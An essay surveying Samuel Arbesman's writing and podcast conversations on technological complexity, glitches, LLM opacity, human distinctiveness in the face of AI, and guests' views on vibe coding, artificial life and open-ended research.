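# Samuel Arbesman's newsletter writing and podcast conversations on AI

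## Arbesman, his outlets and his view that nobody fully understands modern technology

Samuel Arbesman is a complexity scientist and writer who comments on AI mostly in his newsletter, Cabinet of Wonders, and on The Orthogonal Bet, a podcast he hosts for the venture capital firm Lux Capital. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and biology from Brandeis University in 2004 and a doctorate in computational biology from Cornell in 2008, according to his biography at Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers. He then held research posts at Harvard Medical School and the Kauffman Foundation. He has written three books: *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012), on how knowledge goes out of date, *Overcomplicated* (2016), on technology that has become too complex for its makers to understand, and *The Magic of Code* (2025), on computing. According to his website, he used to be Lux's scientist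 in residence and is now a venture partner there. He is also an adjunct professor at Case Western Reserve University and a fellow at the Long Now Foundation. Lux invests in young science and technology companies, so Arbesman works in the industry he writes about.

Arbesman writes about AI as one subject among many. In *What is this Cabinet of Wonders*, he promises subscribers letters on "the weird intersection of science + technology + complexity + humanities + wonder", and his recurring themes there are simulation, scientific and technological progress, the magic of code and complexity science. None of the twelve posts listed in his archive from September 2025 to August 2026 has AI in its title. Arbesman (2026) wrote instead about a Nintendo exercise bicycle, the fractal dimension of crumpled paper, the defunct CIA World Factbook and the way the maker of SimCity marketed its games.

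Lux Capital's own newsletter, "Securities", grew out of a digest of science news that Arbesman had compiled for several years. The first issue, published in January 2022, included his essay on the need for new kinds of scientific organisation. That essay is the only "Securities" piece among the selected writings on his website, and it does not discuss AI, so the newsletter seems to add little or nothing to the record of his views on the subject.

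Much of this writing goes back to an older interest in complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts alone. Talking to the podcaster Eric Jorgenson in *Turning Discoveries Into Companies with Sam Arbesman of Lux Capital*, he traced the interest to Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels, in which a mathematician forecasts the fate of a galactic empire from the statistics of its population, although nobody can forecast what any one person will do. Biological, technological and social systems differ, Arbesman said, but underneath they are all "big, complex systems of huge numbers of interacting parts". In *The Half-Life of Facts*, he similarly argues that knowledge behaves roughly like uranium, which decays along a smooth curve even though nobody can say when a given atom will decay. Researchers can measure how quickly findings across a whole field are overturned without being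 able to predict which will be overturned next.

Arbesman favours technological humility, which means accepting that nobody fully understands the large technical systems people rely on, and acting accordingly. He does not see this as a reason for despair, because someone who cannot follow a system's parts may still learn a good deal about the whole. He developed this view with airlines, stock exchanges and web servers as his examples, but it has an obvious application to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

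### The work of many hands

On 8 July 2015, while Arbesman was writing *Overcomplicated*, a computer problem grounded United Airlines' planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the Wall Street Journal's website went down. People on Twitter speculated about attacks by China or the hacker collective Anonymous. Arbesman (2016) begins *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, an extract from the book, with that day and claims that even the people who build and maintain such systems cannot fully understand them.

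If that is right, reading the blueprints more carefully will not be enough, and Arbesman takes his remedy from natural science. Biologists experiment and observe, and over time they learn to predict living things better and even control them a little, without expecting to capture life in a formula. Arbesman thinks people should approach their own machines with the same respect. *The Rise of the Kluges*, a Wall Street Journal review of the book, sets out this comparison and calls him "undoubtedly right", adding that scientists gave up the dream of complete knowledge centuries ago.

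Arbesman's best-known later statement of the view is *What the Microsoft Outage Reveals*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 19 July 2024. That day the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to Windows computers around the world. NextDraft's *Tangled Up in Blue Screen* recounted at the time that some airlines checked passengers in by hand, hospitals delayed surgery, emergency phone lines failed in many US states and people lost access to their bank accounts.

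He attributed the failure to how such systems are built. They are "the work of many hands over the span of many years", and their components may be designed as they are for reasons that nobody remembers. Many systems also involve huge numbers of computers, any one of which might malfunction and bring down the rest, and many run on millions of lines of code that no one fully understands. The point about forgotten reasons is probably the strongest. A large enough team could divide up the work of understanding a very large system, but once the reason for a design is lost, extra staff may not be able to recover it from the code, and an engineer who removes an odd-looking piece cannot be sure what else depends on it.

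Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had said nearly the same thing decades earlier. He told an interviewer whom Eurozine quotes that no individual can fully grasp any large system, and that it is too late to control such systems because they result from a history that "is no longer available". His example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy that researchers in Berlin had developed. It had about ten thousand lines of Fortran, so the systems Arbesman has in mind are hundreds of times larger. Weizenbaum's conclusion was also much darker than Arbesman's.

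*Is our tech making the world too complex* (2014), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns by a writer who works in information technology, responds to an earlier Arbesman essay in the magazine Aeon. The post argues that computer systems have been too complicated for any one person for decades. Arbesman had named the railway as the first complex system that people could not understand, but the post replies that market economies existed for thousands of years before Adam Smith. This seems correct, but it grants Arbesman's claim and disputes only its novelty. It does remove some of the alarm. If traders managed for millennia in an economy that none of them understood, lack of understanding cannot be the whole danger. Much must also depend on what people rely on the system for and how it behaves when part of it breaks.

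### Making systems fail less often

After its diagnosis, the Atlantic essay turns to how to make systems fail less often. Arbesman told subscribers about the essay in the newsletter post *Human Distinctiveness in Different Cultures*, where he describes it as about "how to think about testing and understanding complex systems". So testing is central to his approach, as the comparison with biology would suggest.

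He returned to the subject on 8 August 2024, in a Lux podcast with host Danny Crichton and guest Kolton Andrus. Andrus had worked on fault-tolerant systems at Amazon and Netflix before founding Gremlin, which sells tools for chaos engineering. Chaos engineers deliberately break parts of a system, repeatedly and partly at random, to see whether the rest keeps working. If it does not, they fix the weakness and try again. Lux Capital's *Why engineers are using chaos to make computers more resilient* introduces the conversation and lists among its topics the need for "more technological humility" about how the world's computers depend on one another.

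Andrus uses the method professionally and Arbesman had no part in developing it, but it suits Arbesman's outlook unusually well. A team can switch off one server and see what happens without fully understanding its system, and it can use each unexpected result to correct its understanding.

*The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, discusses Chaos Monkey, the Netflix tool that deliberately causes failures. The tool makes engineers' jobs harder and systems more expensive to run, and it takes years to make those systems more stable. A company under pressure to ship features has little reason to use it.

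Schneier and Raghavan offer a different explanation of the CrowdStrike outage. They blame the market rather than complexity, because the market rewards a company like CrowdStrike for what its product does when everything is working. Ecosystems are complex too, they point out, yet a healthy one has few single points of failure, because when one thing dies others take over. They call this deep complexity and think that technology has only the surface kind. Arbesman also uses nature as a model, but he takes from it a way of studying systems, while Schneier takes a way of building them.

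Laura Nolan, writing for USENIX, an association for people who work on computing systems, criticizes the appeal to complexity even more strongly. Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* is usually cited for the view that complex systems will occasionally surprise their operators whatever anyone does. Nolan writes that most people forget Perrow's other thesis, that most accidents are not of this unpredictable kind. She asks whether CrowdStrike's engineers had the dedicated testers, specialist help and time they needed. She writes that she would not be surprised if some of the fixes the company planned after the outage had already been in its issue tracker before it.

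Nolan and Schneier probably explain better than Arbesman why the 19 July outage happened. One company pushed a bad update, and the damage would have been smaller if the update had gone first to a small share of machines, whether or not anybody understood the whole system. But Arbesman's account better explains why so few people knew beforehand how much of daily life depended on CrowdStrike. As he puts it, nobody appreciates any of this until things go wrong.

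### "In Praise of Glitches"

If people cannot fully understand their machines, the machines will keep surprising them, and Arbesman rather likes such surprises. His newsletter post *In Praise of Glitches*, from the pandemic years, argues for enjoying glitches (unintended behaviours of technical systems) and learning from them.

Arbesman includes some examples purely for delight. One of his first memories of computing is of sitting with his father, who was typing the code for a downhill skiing game into a Commodore VIC-20, a home computer of the early 1980s. An error turned part of the screen into gibberish. Arbesman could not program yet, and he was entranced that such a small mistake could make everything look so different. Later he wrote a simple game in which one circle shot at another. A bug turned the laser fire into a rainbow-coloured beam, which he thought was much better than anything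 he could have planned. In the summer of 2020, players of Microsoft Flight Simulator similarly enjoyed finding a very narrow, impossibly tall skyscraper in Australia and Buckingham Palace rendered as an office complex. He is also fond of the list of corrected errors for the game Dwarf Fortress, which includes "Giraffe is trainable for war".

Other examples are about people's knowledge of the systems they use. In June 2021 a fault at Fastly, a company that stores copies of other sites' pages and serves them quickly, made a large part of the web unreachable for about an hour. Fortune (2021) listed the BBC, the New York Times, PayPal, the White House and the British government's website among those affected. Few users of those sites had any reason to know that Fastly existed. In Arbesman's view, the outage taught them that it did. He argues more generally that bugs are "windows into our technologies"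 because they expose the gap between how people thought a system worked and how it does work.

Clifford Pickover, a researcher and writer, once made a mistake in a piece of code, and it produced images that looked like microscopic organisms. He found them interesting, and the mistake gave him a new set of equations for generating such forms. Arbesman later wrote a program that deliberately injects errors into visualisations, partly to make something pretty and partly to see how the visualisations worked. The second purpose is similar to chaos engineering, but on a scale where nothing can go badly wrong.

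Arbesman limits his praise to glitches that have no drastic consequences and do not affect essential services. Technological failures can be dire, he writes, "and these should be rooted out." He had made much the same distinction in the Aeon essay. In passages that SelfAwarePatterns quotes, he finds a bug in a game intriguing but says a surprise in infrastructure should give people pause.

The Fastly outage is hard to place on either side of that line. It took down a government website, which is an essential service by most definitions. Arbesman can treat it as a lesson because an hour's interruption did limited harm, but he could classify it that way only once everybody knew how long it had lasted. CrowdStrike's update was also a single fault at an obscure supplier, yet it belongs on the other side of the line.

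### Errors that nobody notices

Arbesman's examples in the post come from conventional software, but his claim that nobody fully understands the system carries over easily to LLMs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes "something fiendishly complex happening inside the system" that people can neither fully explain nor predict (*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, 2025). He finds this very scary and sounds much more alarmed than Arbesman.

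LLMs are opaque for a different reason, however. Somebody wrote each line of a banking system or an operating system, usually for a purpose, and these systems are hard to understand because people have forgotten those purposes. An automatic training process set the billions of numbers inside an LLM, so there was never an author's reason to forget. "Many hands over many years" may describe the text that the model learned from and the software around it, but it does not explain why the model gives one answer and not another. Arbesman's conclusion holds for LLMs, arguably more strongly, but his 2024 explanation mostly does not apply to them.

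Arbesman's praise of glitches is harder to apply to LLMs. In all but one of his examples, the error was plain to see: gibberish filled the screen, a tower stood where players knew there was none, or websites would not load. Pickover's bug was less obvious, and there Arbesman says that people have to be "attuned" to glitches to learn from them. When an LLM lacks a fact, it can produce a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one. Someone who already knows the answer may catch the error and even find it funny, but people often ask because they do not know the answer.

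Arbesman's exemption for dire failures settles part of this. If a hospital relies on an LLM for drug doses, a false answer is nothing to delight in, and under his rule the hospital and the developer should root out such errors. But the rule sorts failures by their consequences, so somebody has to find the failure first, and the rule doesn't help with an error that passes for a correct answer. The developer can't always sort failures in advance either, because the same invented fact may be used in a pub quiz or a legal brief, and the model's output looks the same in both.

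His older advice from *Overcomplicated* is more useful here than the praise of glitches. A tester can find out how often an LLM gives false answers without knowing how it works inside, by asking it questions and recording the answers, much as a biologist would observe an unfamiliar animal. But this works only for someone who already has the right answers to compare with, and most people who ask a chatbot a question do not have them.

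## 2023 and 2024: what remains human when AI can do more

In a short newsletter post, probably sent in mid-2023 to judge by the links at the end, Arbesman asks where it leaves people if software can do what they thought only they could do. Readers of *Overcomplicated* might have expected him to respond to ChatGPT with another essay on machines that nobody understands. One subscriber commented that he had been asking himself where Arbesman was in the conversation about AI, and that he had expected something on the technology, or on the day when AI becomes too complicated for people to handle.

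Arbesman had been watching AI's growing abilities and society's reactions to them. Some people feared for their jobs, some thought about how to extend their own abilities, and some had no idea what to expect. He writes that AI seems to reduce anyone who encounters it to "an atavistic version of themselves". He separates worries about automation and job security from "a certain amount of existential dread", and the post is almost entirely about the dread.

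### The shrinking list

Arbesman starts with three abilities that people have thought were unique to humans, which are tool use, language and passing on culture, and says that other animals have them all. The evidence for tools and culture is strong. Language is more doubtful, since many linguists think no other animal has anything like human grammar, and he doesn't argue the point. Machines can now also do things that once seemed uniquely human, such as playing checkers and chess and producing art and "mediocre poetry".

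He borrows the pattern from *The Most Human Human* (2011), Brian Christian's book about being one of the humans in a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with people and programs and try to tell which is which. Christian repeats a joke by the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert that every psychologist must at some point write a version of "The Sentence", which begins "The human being is the only animal that". Christian comments that the story of people's sense of self is a story of failed versions of The Sentence, and that people now have machines to worry about as well as animals.

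Chess is the main example. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued that playing it well took sophisticated thought. When IBM's computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He changed his mind before the computer had won a match, since Kasparov won in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later.

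Arbesman describes this as moving the goalposts, which is a little unfair. Hofstadter had a theory about what chess demands, and he changed his mind when a machine that searched through enormous numbers of positions provided evidence against it. But the way he changed it does illustrate Arbesman's point, because he kept thought exclusive to humans by no longer counting chess as thought. Anyone who does that each time a machine succeeds will end up counting very little as thought.

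A run of failed Sentences doesn't prove that every future one will fail. Arbesman claims only that human uniqueness "might all go away", which is about as much as the history supports. That is enough for his argument, because anyone who bases their self-respect on being unique has a problem as soon as losing that uniqueness is a real possibility.

The list can extend beyond abilities such as chess to being alive, which researchers already simulate in software. On 18 August 2023 Arbesman joined Danny Crichton and the researcher Olaf Witkowski on a Lux podcast about this field, known as artificial life. Researchers let the simulations run for long periods and watch what evolves. According to the episode description, which My Podcast Data reproduces, these systems often show patterns reminiscent of natural life. The description presents this as support for the idea that some principles of life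 hold in both biology and software. That is the programme's wording and not necessarily Arbesman's, and a pattern that resembles life may still be far from life.

### The God of the gaps

The second step is an analogy with theology. If someone defines God as whatever science has not explained, then evolution, astrophysics, cosmology and neuroscience each leave less to call God, until, in Arbesman's words, "God is defined into nonexistence by the march of progress." Theologians call this the God of the gaps, usually as a warning. Arbesman thinks that people who define humanity by what machines can't do are making the same mistake and should expect the same result.

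Others have made the same comparison. The technology critic L. M. Sacasas, whom Walbert (2026) quotes, describes a "human of the gaps" model, in which people look for the human essence in whatever a machine cannot yet do, whether physical, cognitive or creative. He calls this approach misguided, as it was when people applied it to God. In an article, the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, similarly lists "Humanity of the Gaps" as a pitfall for Christians who join the debate on AI. It compares the present to 1895, when people still called the car a horseless carriage because they had no category for it. It argues that society is deciding whether to treat AI as a tool, a servant, an intimate partner or a god.

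The two cases differ in a way that supports Arbesman's argument. When biologists explained how eyes evolved, they removed a reason for believing in God, because believers had offered God as the explanation. When a program wins at chess, nobody loses the ability to play. The win only shortens the list of things that people alone can do, which takes nothing from a person who never relied on that list.

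Arbesman's position is harder than that of a Christian who gives up on the gaps. The Christian can still rely on the doctrine that God made people in his own image, whatever machines turn out to do. Sacasas objects to looking for the human essence in the wrong place, which allows that there may be a right one. Arbesman has to say what people should value instead without any such foundation.

### Quintessential humanity

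Arbesman thinks people should ask what is quintessentially human, meaning "the features of our humanity that we care most about", instead of what is uniquely human. His examples are spending time with family, writing blog posts, gardening and playing chess. AI may be able to do some of these things, and he thinks that is fine.

Hofstadter coped with Deep Blue by lowering his opinion of chess, but people who simply enjoyed the game had no need to revise their view of it, and they kept playing. In December 2024, Arbesman gave an example of his own in *Cabinet of Wonders*. He wrote about designing a typeface as a hobby, though he could hardly expect to be the only person doing it, or the best.

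Arbesman makes the post's best argument in half a sentence, granting that AI can write poetry but adding that "so can a non-trivial fraction of other human beings." Most poets have always known that other people wrote better poems, and they wrote anyway, so it is unclear why a machine's poems should stop them when Keats's did not. This seems right for amateurs. It is less convincing for people who sell their poems, because their human rivals were fairly few and expected payment.

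"Time with family" differs from the other examples because its value depends on who does it, not on how well they do it. A program can play the same game of chess that a person plays, but it can't spend a father's afternoon with his children for him. Even if it entertained them better than he does, he would still be absent. So some of what people care about does belong to them alone. Arbesman is so keen to give up uniqueness that he overlooks this kind of example, which better software does not obviously threaten.

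The word "quintessential" may also add little to the argument. Arbesman writes that "each of us must determine" their own quintessence, so one person's may be gardening and another's chess, and "quintessentially human" then seems to mean little more than "what I care about most". He anticipates part of this objection, writing that he is not proposing "some metaphysical essence for why humans are put on this Earth" and that it is up to each person to give their life meaning. That is consistent, but it gives up the claim about humanity that the phrase seemed to make. A year or so later, he summarized the argument as caring more about "what we want to be doing", and this plainer version loses very little.

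The word probably does add advice to stop and think. The post refers readers to Arbesman's list of modern wisdom literature, and a person who has worked out what they care about is less likely to panic each time a new model appears. But since everyone chooses for themselves, Arbesman can't tell anyone that they have chosen badly. A professional might care most about being the best in the world at something, a fairly common ambition among very skilled people, and a stronger machine would take that away. Arbesman could advise this person to want something else, but his account gives him no grounds for doing so.

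### When other people need the work

The post ends by returning to Christian, who expected the year computers first passed the Turing test to be historic. He most wanted to see the year after it, when people would recover from the defeat and learn to be "better friends, artists, teachers, parents, lovers". Arbesman says that the test has been passed and that "we are in that year now". He doesn't name a particular trial, though his point hardly depends on one.

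The quotation fits Arbesman's argument less well than he seems to think. Christian's people get up to win the next round, so they are still comparing themselves with the machine, the habit Arbesman has just spent a page trying to break. Christian's list is also quite different from Arbesman's. Arbesman's gardening and chess can be worthwhile without benefiting anyone else, but the friends, teachers and parents on Christian's list matter largely because somebody needs them.

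That difference points to a gap in the argument. A teacher may love teaching partly because her pupils would not have learned algebra without her. If they learn it faster from software, she can still explain equations to a class, but Arbesman's advice to care about what she wants to be doing will not bring back what she has lost. She wanted to be useful, and whether she is useful depends on the alternatives. The same is true of nurses, translators and many programmers. Arbesman could reply that being useful was never their quintessence, but by his own rule they decide that for themselves.

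Friendship raises a related problem. If AI can talk like a friend, that may well be fine for someone who enjoys being a friend, as Arbesman suggests, but anyone talking to an apparent friend has an interest in knowing whether it is a person. Below the post, Arbesman links without discussion to *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay arguing that companies that use AI to generate fake people commit "an immoral act of vandalism" and should be liable for it.

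### Boring jobs

Arbesman makes only one comment about employment in the post: "Can AI do boring and crappy jobs? Hooray." He didn't regard such jobs as quintessentially human anyway. Most people who do them would probably agree, and would add that they do them for the money. A clerk who loses a dull job may keep everything that gives his life meaning and still be unable to pay the rent. The post is about meaning and doesn't address income, though Arbesman returned to the subject of employment in 2026, claiming that work will outlast jobs.

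"Hooray" also seems premature for people at the start of their careers, who often learn a trade by doing its dull parts first. A junior lawyer checks documents, for example, and a junior programmer fixes small bugs. If AI takes over those parts, employers may have less reason to hire beginners, who would then have fewer chances to learn the interesting work.

### Is the worry Western?

On 1 August 2024 Arbesman returned to the subject in *Human Distinctiveness in Different Cultures* and asked whether the concern might be Western rather than universal. He quotes a passage from *Fluke* in which the political scientist Brian Klaas suggests that the animals people lived among may have shaped their view of themselves. Around the time of the birth of Christianity, people in the Middle East and Europe lived mostly among camels, cows, goats, mice and dogs, which are not much like people, so it felt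 true that humans stood apart from nature. Many Eastern religions stressed unity with nature instead, and one theory is that this was partly because their followers lived near monkeys and apes and recognized themselves in them. Hinduism has the monkey god Hanuman, the Chu kingdom in China revered gibbons, and "orangutan" means "man of the forest".

Arbesman likes the idea but doesn't quite trust it. He compares it to *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond's book explaining the fortunes of whole societies by their geography, and admits to "the risk of creating too much determinism here". He adds in a footnote that the Talmud describes certain parallels between humans and great apes. This counts somewhat against the theory, since the Talmud comes from the region where people supposedly saw no resemblance between themselves and animals.

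Arbesman cites two papers to show that old circumstances can have long effects. *Portage and Path Dependence* concerns places where people once carried boats or cargo overland between navigable waters. Nobody needs the portages any more, yet they still have some effect on those places. *Frontier Culture* examines whether living in areas that were once the American frontier still affects what people believe. A reader complained under the post that the portage paper ignores Atlanta, which began as a railway town and is now, by his account, bigger than all the portage cities on the paper's map put together. He conceded that this was mostly beside the point, but it is a reminder that early advantages can be overtaken.

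The portage case is also much easier to study than the religious one. There are many portage sites, so researchers can compare them with similar places that had no portage. There are only a few major religious traditions, and they influenced one another and differ in far more than their local wildlife. Klaas's theory may be true, but a few suggestive examples aren't enough to establish it.

Even if the theory is true, it is about animals. Someone who feels kinship with gibbons may not feel any with a language model, which is not part of nature in the same way. Surveys could show whether people in India or China are less troubled than Europeans when AI takes over things that only humans used to do, but Arbesman cites none. And if living near apes made it hard to believe that humans stand apart, living with machines that hold conversations might gradually have the same effect on people in the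 West.

Arbesman concludes only that people should be more aware of the ideas and history behind their thinking and take them less for granted. This lends some support to his earlier post, because a preoccupation that arose from local circumstances may be easier to give up, although where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. He could also have applied the lesson to his own advice that each person must work out their own quintessence. That advice is itself rather individualist, and the subtitle of *Frontier Culture* refers to the roots of "rugged individualism" in the United States. Someone from a tradition in which family or religion largely settles what matters in a life might find the advice as parochial as the worry it addresses.

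## The Orthogonal Bet: conversations on AI, 2024 to 2026

Arbesman's podcast takes its name from an argument about progress, which he first recorded as an introduction to the show and then published in his newsletter. *A Personal Philosophy* starts with the complex systems around people, in which a small change may have a large effect and a large change may have none. Nobody can therefore know how a given advance will change the world. Arbesman calls this the "Veil of Progress" and thinks that no amount of scientific knowledge will lift it. But ideas are connected in ways people don't expect, so someone who studies biology may learn something about computation. He therefore proposes making an "orthogonal bet", which means pursuing whatever is interesting, strange and weird because it might lead to advances that nobody can foresee.

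Arbesman's argument works only if interest is at least a rough guide to what will prove useful, and he doesn't argue for that in the essay. If nobody can predict which ideas will matter, an interesting idea may be no more likely to matter than a dull one, and dull topics have unexpected connections too. This omission hardly matters when he is choosing guests, because a poor choice wastes only an hour or so. Kenneth Stanley, one of those guests, applied a similar idea to a research laboratory in 2025, where the omission matters more.

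The bet explains Arbesman's choice of guests. According to Lux Capital's *The Orthogonal Bet* listing, he has interviewed a man who names companies for a living, the author of a history of the Soviet space programme, and Dave Jilk, an entrepreneur who wrote an epic poem narrated by the first AI with general, human-like intelligence. AI often comes up even when it is not the main subject, as it did in the conversation about naming.

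The Orthogonal Bet began in 2024 as a mini-series within Riskgaming, the Lux Capital podcast that Danny Crichton hosts. It got its own feed in 2025, and by 8 April 2026 Lux had published 77 episodes there, including those from the mini-series.

### Absurd machines

The first guest was Matt Webb, a designer whose inventions include a clock that tells the time in rhymes composed by AI. In Lux Capital's *A technology vibe shift from utopian Star Trek to absurdist Douglas Adams*, Webb argues that new technology now resembles Adams's comic novels, in which robots are grumpy and doors sigh, rather than the orderly future of Star Trek. His main example is LLMs, which he describes as the internet collected, shredded and piled into a heap that people can talk to and that talks back.

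Arbesman asked whether all this playfulness might be a way of "whistling past the graveyard", with people making fun things to avoid thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, had anticipated many of today's worries about it. Webb replied that he plays on purpose, to break his usual habits of thought. When he designed AI teammates, he modelled them on dolphins and had them squeak so that he would stop assuming they should behave like human colleagues. That is a good reason for a designer to play, but it doesn't answer Arbesman's question about danger.

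Later in the conversation Arbesman said that new technology is always messy and imperfect, that this is fine, and that people needn't treat it with the reverence many companies would like. He had taken the same attitude in "In Praise of Glitches", and here too it needs an exception for failures that do serious harm.

Another guest in 2024, Alex Komoroske, had worked on strategy at Google and Stripe and was starting a company concerned with AI and privacy. He prefers bottom-up improvisation to the rigid plans that managers often impose on large organisations, and he applied the same outlook to AI, trying to separate the hype from the reality. In *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (Komoroske, 2025), he and his collaborators argue that some software leaves people nourished and some leaves them with regret, and that AI makes the difference more important. They want AI to serve "human agency and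 collective flourishing". If Komoroske is right about organisations, though, a chief executive who signs the manifesto can't simply order the company to build such software.

### Copying the conditions for intelligence

Tarin Ziyaee, who had worked on machine learning at Apple and Meta, came on the show on 2 October 2024 to talk about artificial life. Arbesman disclosed that he was advising Ziyaee's new company.

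In Lux Capital's *Artificial Life and Robotic Evolution*, Ziyaee says that AI researchers have become good at copying the outcomes of intelligence, such as playing chess, but have neglected the process that led to intelligence. They had already learned part of this lesson from deep learning, the method behind LLMs. Researchers used to specify by hand which features of an image a program should look for, but they got much better results when they set up the right conditions, added data and computing power, and let the features emerge. Ziyaee wants to let intelligence itself emerge in the same way.

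He thinks intelligence arises under hardship, when organisms must survive on limited energy, time and space. Creatures that float around absorbing sunlight don't need to be clever. His company therefore planned to put creatures into large numbers of harsh simulated worlds, where they would become very good at controlling their own bodies. They could then learn to control robots as tools, much as a person learning to drive already knows how to move and only has to learn how the car works. Arbesman summed this up as "whatever doesn't kill you makes you smarter".

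Arbesman also suggested that a hallmark of true intelligence might be a compressed model of the world that works in unforeseen situations. Ziyaee said "perhaps" but put more emphasis on experiment. An animal that sees something ambiguous will squint at it, walk round it or poke it, whereas developers usually collect more pictures when a program is uncertain.

They agreed that evolution does more than optimise. It keeps features that have no use yet, such as a sixth finger, and one of them may become valuable when conditions change. Arbesman said this takes a touch of "messy wastefulness".

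Ziyaee's own plan was less wasteful than that suggests. He intended to have existing AI systems watch over the simulated worlds and pick winners, as a farmer grows more of the best crop, which requires knowing in advance what to select for. When Arbesman asked how such work should be organised, Ziyaee said that researchers who want to try things and see what happens probably belong in nonprofits. He compared his company to the Apollo programme, which had one clear goal, and said the field needed more such efforts. This goes against the spirit of the orthogonal bet, but Arbesman didn't challenge it and asked about the team.

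### Software without reading the code

Between 18 June and 9 July 2025, three of Arbesman's four guests talked about AI. The novelist Eliot Peper talked about inventing lore around AI agents, the journalist Clive Thompson about vibe coding, and Stanley about open-endedness.

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI, with little or no attention to the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, as Lux Capital noted in its newsletter that summer. Clive Thompson, who wrote *Coders* (2019), a book about programmers, got to know computers in the 1970s and 1980s, gave up coding and later returned to it. According to The Orthogonal Bet's *Clive Thompson on the Ramifications of "Vibe Coding"* (2025), he and Arbesman talked about creative coding, programming with AI, computational thinking, the literary nature of code and the future of coding education.

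Some of those subjects, such as code as literature and vibe coding, are hard to reconcile. One reason to regard code as a kind of literature is that it shows other programmers how its author thought about the problem, as well as instructing a machine. But someone who vibe codes may publish a program without having read it.

For small personal projects, the gain may easily be worth the loss. Webb had described building a website in 20 minutes for 20 dollars, with GPT doing the part that runs on the server. It would normally have taken him about four days. He compared this to a decade of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years. That is roughly right if he meant eight-hour days, since the job then went about 96 times faster, which is between six and seven doublings, or about ten years at the 18-month rate. But this was one website, and Webb had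 enough experience to judge whether it worked.

He had also just made his first iPhone app, which shows an arrow pointing to the centre of the galaxy, for himself and three or four other people. He borrowed the writer Robin Sloan's description of an app as a "home-cooked meal". If such an app breaks, its maker can simply throw it away.

Software of this kind becomes a problem when other people depend on it. In 2024 Arbesman had explained that systems become incomprehensible because many people build them over many years and forget why they made their choices. With vibe coding, one person can spend an afternoon producing a program that nobody understands. If a company then builds on it, the next engineer can't find out from the author why an odd-looking piece is there, because the author never knew.

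Computational thinking usually means breaking a task into steps precise enough for a machine to follow. This should still help someone who only describes programs to an AI, since a vague description often produces the wrong program. But students have mostly learned to think this way by writing programs that failed and working out why. If the AI both writes and fixes the programs, teachers may need to find another way for students to practise.

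Arbesman discussed AI and programming again on 1 April 2026 with Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock, a co-founder of the Recurse Center, which has run retreats for programmers since 2011. People go there to work at the edge of their abilities and become better programmers, so they may get little out of a finished program that an AI wrote, whereas Webb wanted an app and it made little difference to him who wrote the code.

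### Search without an objective

Kenneth Stanley has worked at universities, Uber and OpenAI, and now leads research on open-endedness at the company Lila Sciences. He co-wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Jim O'Shaughnessy, who interviewed him on another podcast, Infinite Loops, introduced Stanley's central claim that ambitious objectives can blind people to the stepping stones that make breakthroughs possible.

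An open-ended system keeps producing increasingly interesting things on its own. Stanley's main examples, in Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, are evolution and civilisation. Evolution started with something like a single cell and has been branching ever since. Civilisation isn't converging on a final invention either. Engineers developed vacuum tubes in the early 1900s to detect radio signals, and some forty years later others used thousands of them to build electronic computers. Someone trying to build such a computer in 1900 would have had little reason to start with radio.

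In most machine learning, by contrast, developers choose a score, such as the share of test questions a system answers correctly, and adjust the system to raise it. Stanley objects that the route to a major advance is usually roundabout, so the score can mislead them. A walker in thick fog who tries to reach the highest peak by only stepping uphill will probably end up on top of a nearby hill. Mathematicians call this a local optimum. Every step from there leads down, so she would have to descend before she could reach the peak.

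Stanley thinks the leading AI companies may be climbing such a hill. They used to back several approaches, but the success of LLMs drew most of the resources into one. He accepts that the breakthrough was real and that investing in it made sense. He doesn't want researchers to start over, and says a better path might still use LLMs. But he worries that the heads of these companies all describe the future the same way, and that benchmarks guide so much of the work. He points out that people remember their ancestors for what they made, not for their test scores.

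This warning is hard to test. A company heading for a local optimum would see good results until it got there, so good results don't count against Stanley. LLMs have improved greatly since he spoke, but he could say he expected that. He also declined to name the best alternatives, partly because his point was general and partly because he was keeping his best ideas to himself. His strongest evidence is the history of neural networks, which most researchers once considered outdated and which succeeded because a few people kept working on them. But that example leaves out the people who stuck with unfashionable ideas that failed, and a company deciding how much to spend on alternatives would need to know how many there were.

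Stanley's advice on organising research is easier to act on. He thinks a large company should set up a separate group for unusual work and exempt it from company targets. If managers tell researchers to explore freely but pay bonuses for results, the researchers will pursue the bonuses. Arbesman agreed that such a group will struggle if it has to follow everyone else's rules, and asked whether a start-up might do better. Stanley thought a start-up would have more freedom, since its staff wouldn't have to eat lunch beside colleagues whose projects were already succeeding, but far less money. Both men had some stake in the answer, because Stanley leads a team in this area and Lux invests in young companies that would benefit if the large ones had missed something.

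### How much to specify

Stanley makes a stronger case than Arbesman does in "A Personal Philosophy". Arbesman says nobody can predict which ideas will bring progress, and Stanley adds that measuring progress can lead people away from it. He also partly explains why interest should be a guide. Explorers heading west across North America couldn't say what they would find, but they had reason to expect to find more that was useful there than in the polar ice. He thinks experienced researchers have similar intuitions about promising directions, and that funders rarely ask about them.

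He suggested some ways for funders to use those intuitions. They could give each reviewer very few votes but let a single vote fund a project, or look for projects that other scientists would give up something of their own to see go ahead. Arbesman mentioned another proposal, to fund the ideas that divide reviewers most sharply, once they have passed a basic test of reasonableness. A funding agency could test fairly directly whether interest predicts anything by trying any of these with part of its budget and comparing the results with those of its usual method.

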